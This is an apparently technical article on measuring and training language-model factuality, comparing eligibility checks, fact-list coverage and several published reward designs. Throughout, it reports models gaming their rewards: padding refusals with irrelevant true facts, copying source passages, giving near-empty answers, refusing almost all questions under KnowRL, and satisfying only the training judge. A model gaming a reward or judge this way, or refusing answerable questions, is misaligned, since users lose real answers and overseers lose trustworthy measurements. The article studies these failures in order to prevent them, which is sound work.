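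As judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models identically, and their scores differed by at most 1.8 points for any model. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on which of the two is the judge. It doesn't show that the scores match human opinion, because the comparison included no human judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the first drafts of the questions and checks, which people then revised. If the final lists still favour facts that Gemini tends to mention, changing the judge wouldn't reveal it, because every judge used the same lists.

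### Coverage measures and eligibility checks compared

An eligibility check is the only one of these methods that needs nothing except the request and the response.

| | Eligibility check | F1@K | List of reference facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A definition of a sufficient answer | A target for each type of request | A checked list for each request |
| Work per response | One call per judge | Extracting and checking every claim | One decision per listed fact |
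| Where opinion comes in | How much is enough | The target, and how finely to split claims | Which facts belong on the list |
| Vague answer | Should fail | Low score, but so does a concise full answer | Little or no coverage |
| Two of six points | May pass | Depends on the target | 33% |
| Refusal padded with general facts | Should fail | Can score high | No coverage |
| Full answer with invented extras | Passes | Loses precision | Loses nothing unless the extras contradict the evidence |
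| Correct report that the document lacks the answer | Fails without a special rule | Low score | Full coverage, if the list includes that fact |

A good judge would fail a short, evasive answer, but the 2024 FACTS judges missed most ineligible responses. Giving the judge a list of facts to look for makes the task easier, because the judge doesn't have to work out what is missing.

F1@K takes little work to set up but is expensive to run. In 2024, Song and colleagues spent $1,038 scoring 400 GPT-4o responses with prompted commercial models, or about $2.60 per response. They then trained smaller models to do the same work, but extracting the claims still took about four hours on one graphics processor. Reference lists take more work at the start and less later, because the same lists can be used to score every new model. If writing and checking a list takes half an hour, 200 requests take 100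 hours. The reviewers also need to know the subject. GAMUT's developers used a small in-house team because general annotators couldn't improve on the model's draft lists.

Scoring coverage against a list of facts still involves judgement, but the list makes the decisions easier to inspect. Someone who disagrees with a coverage score can point to a fact that shouldn't be on the list, whereas someone who disagrees with a verdict of "Major Issue(s)" can only dispute the judge's explanation.

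### When to use both

Most evaluators can't write a list of essential facts for every request, especially in a product where users ask new questions every day. They can instead run the eligibility check on every response and write lists for a random sample of 100 to 200 requests. The sample shows how complete the passing responses are. It also helps test the eligibility judge, because a response that covers none of the essential facts should normally have failed.

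If every request already has a list of facts the answer should contain, coverage can replace most of the eligibility check. The evaluator should still label open refusals separately, since they have the same zero coverage as evasive answers. When a document lacks something the user asked for, the list should include that absence as a fact. A precision measure is also necessary, because a model can cover every item on the list and still invent other claims.

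F1@K is most useful for open-ended surveys of a topic when nobody has time to write lists of expected facts. The evaluator should fix K in advance, publish it, and keep it the same when adding models to the comparison. The evaluator should also remove duplicate and irrelevant claims before counting, and use an eligibility check to catch padded refusals.

Reporting coverage separately from the adjusted factuality score makes the results easier to interpret. Suppose two models both have an adjusted score of 70%, but in the responses that produced that score, one model covers 85% of the essential facts and the other covers 55%. Averaging coverage into the factuality score would show that the first model is better, but not that the second model's main fault is leaving out essential facts.

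## Using the check when models are trained on the score

On a leaderboard, an eligibility check screens responses from models that, as far as possible, have not been trained to pass it. Training on the score is a harder test of the check, because the model writes several responses to each prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Any kind of poor response the score doesn't penalise then becomes more common, which researchers call reward hacking.

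A judge's measured error rates can stop applying once a model is trained on the score. Suppose a judge catches 90% of one-sentence evasive answers but only 10% of long, vague ones. If an untrained model writes equal numbers of both, the judge catches half of them overall. Training makes the one-sentence answers rare because they usually score zero, so the overall catch rate falls towards 10% even though the judge hasn't changed.

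The 2024 FACTS panel would probably have been too weak to use in training, because it caught at most 19% of ineligible responses in the labelled set. If each claim is 98% likely to be supported, an evasive answer with two claims passes the grounding check 96% of the time, so it would score at least 0.78 on average with this panel. A full answer with thirty claims would average at most 0.55. Training on the adjusted score would favour evasive answers unless the panel caught more than 43% of them, and even the best single judge caught only 37%.

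### A reward with three terms

Researchers at Meta designed a reward to prevent several kinds of reward hacking. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they revised in July 2026, they train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to reason about its facts before answering. They first fine-tuned it on its own most precise answers to about 3,000 prompts. In the next stage, the model wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 other prompts, and the training favoured answers that scored above the average of the four. The reward is

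F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [judged better than a reference answer],

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web searches support, both counted with VeriScore. The bracket is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ are weights. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

These are the first two terms for four answers, using natural logarithms:

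| Answer | F / (T + 1) | log(1 + F) | Sum with λ = 0.01 | Sum with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 true claim | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 10 true claims | 0.91 | 2.40 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| 45 true claims, 5 false | 0.88 | 3.83 | 0.92 | 1.27 |

The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also halves the score of an answer that gives one safe fact. This effect shrinks quickly as the number of claims grows, so an answer with ten safe claims scores slightly higher on the first term than one with 45 true claims and five errors. The detail term reverses that order when λ is 0.1 but not when it is 0.01.

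This reward encourages guessing much less than F1@K does. For the answer with 45 true claims out of 50, another claim raises the first term only if it is more than 88% likely to be supported. Adding the detail term with λ = 0.1 lowers that threshold to 79%. The threshold under F1@K with a target of 64 is 39%.

### What each term did

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that rewarding precision alone can make a model write much shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well led to a different problem. In an early experiment, the researchers asked the model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work weren't readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, so the answer scored high on both precision and detail.

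The published comparison averages results over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
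| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 under the precision reward, while the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, so the table doesn't show answers losing detail at this stage. The added 1 in the denominator may explain this, since it penalises very short answers. Answers had lost detail earlier, when fine-tuning on the most precise answers cut supported claims to 17.5.

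The evidence that models learn to give less relevant answers is stronger. Adding the detail term to the precision term gave the highest precision in the table and raised the number of supported claims by more than a quarter, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Judged only on the two factuality measures, this model was better than both the untrained model and the one trained on precision alone. The researchers examined its answers and found that it had improved both numbers by adding correct but general statements that had less to do with the question.

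The relevance term fixed most of this. The main model was trained with only the precision and relevance terms, without the detail term. Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, and it gives 23% more supported claims. Its win rate ranged from 47.1% on Factory, a set of deliberately hard prompts, to 65.2% on LongFact.

No human checked these results, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Their example of a good answer, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, leaves out a founder and a figure for emergency visits that the untrained model had invented. But it states the hospital's address and founding year twice each. VeriScore can count near-duplicate claims separately, so some of the 23% increase could come from repetition.

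### How the third term differs from an eligibility check

Like an eligibility check, the relevance term uses a yes-or-no verdict from a judge that is given the request but not the evidence. Under the judge prompt, the verdict also need not depend on whether the facts are correct. The judge is the untrained model, which writes its own answer to the question and then decides which of the two answers is better.

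FACTS Grounding and the Meta reward differ mainly in how the verdict affects the score. An ineligible response scores zero on FACTS Grounding, but an irrelevant answer loses only the 0.1 bonus under the Meta reward. The padded refusal about the garden designer Diego Suarez came from a model that Amatya and colleagues trained with the Meta method, and the precision term alone gives it 0.93. An answer about the right man with 15 of 20 claims supported would get 15/21, or 0.71, and only 0.81 with the bonus. If the reward multiplied the precision term by an eligibility verdict of 0 or 1 instead of adding a bonus, the refusal would get 0 and the relevant answer would get 0.71.

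The small bonus can still affect training, because training compares answers to the same prompt. If two answers score 0.85 and 0.88 for precision, a 0.1 bonus for the first reverses their order. But the bonus can't make up for the large gain in precision that a model can get by changing the subject to one it answers more accurately.

The Meta judge also compares answers instead of deciding whether one is sufficient. A complete answer gets no bonus if the reference answer is slightly better, and an evasive answer can get the bonus if the reference answer is worse. The reward shouldn't be multiplied by this verdict, because a model as good as the reference model would then score zero about half the time. A judge that decides whether an answer is sufficient would work better as a multiplier. But if it rejected all four answers to a prompt, they would all score zero and the model would learn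 nothing from that prompt.

If a model has no information about a person, the best reply to a question about them is to say so, but neither version rewards that. VeriScore would count no claims in "I don't have any information about him", so the reply's precision term is zero. Adding facts about gardens raises the term to 0.93. An eligibility check would remove the reward for this padding, but a developer who wants the model to say when it lacks information also has to give abstentions some credit.

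### Preference pairs matched for length

Another way to guard against short answers is to choose the training examples carefully. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. If the more precise response is always marked as better, the model may simply learn to write less, because responses often become more precise by leaving out false claims, which also tends to make them shorter.

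To train a version of their model this way, the Meta researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and kept the pair with the largest difference in precision. The difference had to be more than 0.1, and the lengths had to be within about 10% of each other. If the better response had 300 words, for example, the worse one needed between 273 and 333. They dropped prompts with no suitable pair, which left 3,700 pairs.

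Matching the lengths of the responses in each pair prevented the shortening but not the drop in quality. The trained model gave 25.7 supported claims per response, compared with 23.5 for the untrained model, and its precision was 22.8 points higher. These figures are close to the main model's, but the length-matched model's win rate was only 37.8%. Even when the lengths match, the more precise response in a pair can be the one that goes off topic or gives safer generalities. A developer could add an eligibility judge at this stage and drop any pair whose more precise response fails the check. This would take little computation, because each response needs judging only once.

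### Rewarding coverage of a list

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from Baidu, uses lists of facts to keep a model from saying too little. For each training prompt, the researchers sampled eight answers from the model before this training, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the important ones that it supported. The lists for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, had about 11 facts each. During training, the model was rewarded for covering the listed facts, for not contradicting them, and for making claims that a separate small model rated as truthful.

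The results below are for that 14-billion-parameter model. Precision and recall come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. The target for recall is 32 supported claims. The win rates compare each trained model with the untrained one.

| Factuality reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | | |
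| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| List only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Half list, half truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

Training on truthfulness alone nearly halved recall on LongWiki. On LongFact and Factory, recall rose slightly, but the answers had become much worse, judging by the win rates. As in the Meta comparison, counting supported claims didn't reveal the problem. The reward also included a general quality score, but its weight of 0.1 evidently wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

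The combined reward gave the best balance, though its win rates are high partly because the opponent was weak, a model without chat training that had ten example answers in its prompt. The lists are limited to facts that the untrained model produced in its eight attempts. They can stop a model from leaving out facts it can produce, but they may not include everything a user needs.

### Five training methods on one benchmark

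Amatya and colleagues re-ran five published methods in October 2026, including Meta's, and couldn't fully reproduce the results of any. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on the same four sets of prompts. The table shows precision on 490 biographies before and after they removed irrelevant claims.

| Method | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
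|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Meta's method | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

With two exceptions, none of the methods was significantly better than the untrained model overall. FAITH had higher precision once irrelevant claims were removed, but only because its answers contained almost no information. Meta's method scored 0.017 higher on F1@K for relevant claims, but this gain was no longer statistically significant when the target changed from 20 claims to 23.

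The comparison isn't a fair test of the Meta method at full strength. Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. When they first tried to reproduce the original results, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on other factual requests, compared with originally reported gains of about 20 points on both. With a tenth of the training, they got very roughly a tenth of the gain, which is consistent with the published result but doesn't confirm it. The number of supported claims fell slightly in the rerun instead of rising.

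The relevance term had no measurable effect at this scale. Amatya and colleagues left it out of their first run by mistake, then trained again with it and got nearly the same results. The term added about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

In the rerun of Meta's method, 36% of the biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. One reply to a request for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple in China instead and scored 0.84 for precision. Another answered a question about Rangi Te Kanawa with facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

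These examples show that the reward can be exploited, but they don't show that training made irrelevance more common. The other methods that gave long answers had irrelevant claims in up to 46% of biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 points for the model trained with Meta's method. On the other factual requests, the trained model lost more, 15.3 points against 12.7. The relevance labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers checked a sample, and among the claims they agreed on, they confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels.

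FAITH failed in the opposite way, with its average biography shrinking from 274 words to three. The drop happened before reinforcement learning, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on short answers to trivia questions, so the reward wasn't the main cause. Since later training often changes little, a developer should run the eligibility check after fine-tuning as well as during reinforcement learning.

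The score for these short answers depends almost entirely on how the evaluator treats responses without claims. On the factual requests, FAITH's precision was 0.101 when responses without claims scored zero. Leaving them out raised it to 0.781, well above the untrained model's 0.618. Judging by the ratio of the two FAITH figures, only about 32 of the 248 responses contained a claim, so the higher precision covers only about an eighth of the model's responses.

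KnowRL, which trains on short questions, shows that rewarding abstention can teach a model to refuse almost every question. Its correctness term gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so on this term refusing scores higher on average whenever the model is less than two thirds likely to be right. In four of five training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. The fifth run, which followed the published recipe, avoided this. But the developers' released model refused 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% before training. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the metric excludes refusals, while the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

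### Copying the source

When the model has a document to work from, it can also raise its score by copying. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages, using a reward equal to the share of sentences the passages support. They count a sentence as copied if at least half its words fall within exact matches of five or more words. On the ASQA question set, 15.3% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported, compared with 4.2% of those it copied.

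If s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the passages support, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

Based on the figures for Qwen3.5-9B, an answer with a third of its sentences copied scores 0.88 on average, and one copied in full scores 0.96. Copying more raises the model's score without making it more reliable when it writes its own sentences.

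Pham and colleagues trained the model on this reward in several ways. In the table, "empty" sentences are the model's own supported sentences that the question alone would also support. The last column shows the share of expected short answers that appeared in the response.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
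| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Preference pairs | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| Preference pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

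The reward rose every time while the share of expected answers fell. With no safeguard, the model copied most of its text and shortened its answers by four fifths. The penalty for drifting kept copying near its original level but more than doubled refusals. The penalty for copying limited copying, but the model then refused nearly two thirds of the questions. Matching the pairs for copying reduced the problem but did not remove it.

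An eligibility check wouldn't catch most copying, and often shouldn't. If the company report states that a six-week plant closure reduced third-quarter revenue, a model that copies this sentence has given the user a reason for the drop. The FACTS eligibility judges also can't detect copying because they don't see the document. They could catch the refusals and empty answers that the copying penalty produced. The 14-word answers would be harder to catch, since many probably gave part of what the user wanted. A developer who wants answers in the model's own words needs a separate text-matching test, which is simple to write but misses close paraphrases.

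Pham and colleagues propose giving a sentence credit only if the model didn't copy it, the passages support it and the question alone does not. The last condition works much like an eligibility check. A user who asks why revenue fell in the third quarter has already implied that something affected it, so "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" would probably get no credit. Testing this condition needs no new prompt, because it runs the same support checker with the question in place of the passages.

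The method also compares individual sentences rather than whole answers. The usual training method makes every sentence in a high-scoring answer more likely, including the empty ones. Adding an eligibility check to the score wouldn't change this, because the check also applies to the whole answer.

Across four models and five sets of questions, this method lowered the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Two judge models rated its answers about equal to the untrained models' answers, but preferred the untrained models' answers to those from every other training method tested. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, and the judge preferred the untrained models' refusals in those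 cases. This method, too, therefore needs a separate rule for justified abstentions.

### Separate judges for training and evaluation

A developer shouldn't measure progress with the judge that supplied the reward, because the model may have learned to make errors that the judge misses. Pham and colleagues trained with one small checker and evaluated with a judge from a different model family and with human annotators. The annotators found 33.2% of one model's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, which is better evidence of improvement than a higher reward.

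The two judges should differ in method as well as model. The Meta researchers used different models to count claims in training and evaluation, but both followed the VeriScore design, which gives credit for irrelevant claims. The evaluation version therefore gave its highest precision score to the model trained on precision and detail, whose answers users would probably have liked least. GPT-4o's comparisons revealed the problem because they measured something other than precision.

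To check eligibility, the developer could use one judge for training and hold back a second that comes from a different company and has a different prompt. Both should score the same responses at regular intervals. If the training judge's pass rate rises from 90% to 98% while the other's stays at 90%, the model is probably learning to satisfy only the training judge. Likewise, a developer who trains against the judges that a public benchmark such as FACTS Grounding uses could raise a model's score there without improving its answers.

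### What to track during training

No single measurement exposed every failure in these experiments:

| What went wrong | What still looked good | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant claims (Meta, precision and detail) | Precision and supported claims | Comparison with the untrained model's answers |
| Mass refusal (KnowRL) | Accuracy on attempted questions | Refusal rate and number of right answers |
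| One-word answers (FAITH) | Biography precision | Length and supported claims |
| Copying (Pham and colleagues) | Share of supported sentences | Text matching, length and expected answers found |

A developer should therefore track average length, supported claims per response, refusals and the eligibility rate from the start of training. If the model works from a source document, the developer should also track how much it copies. The number of supported claims, excluding duplicates and irrelevant claims, is more informative than length alone because a model can lengthen an answer by making things up.

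These measurements need to be frequent. In one KnowRL run, the model refused 7% of the time in the first fifth of training, 34% in the third fifth and 93% in the fourth. Someone who checked at the halfway point could have stopped the run and changed the reward.

People should also label a new sample of responses after training, including some that the judge passed. The original labelled set contains the kinds of evasive answer the untrained model wrote, and the trained model may write other kinds. If the judge's miss rate is higher on the new sample, the developer can add those responses to the labelled set and revise the prompt before training again.
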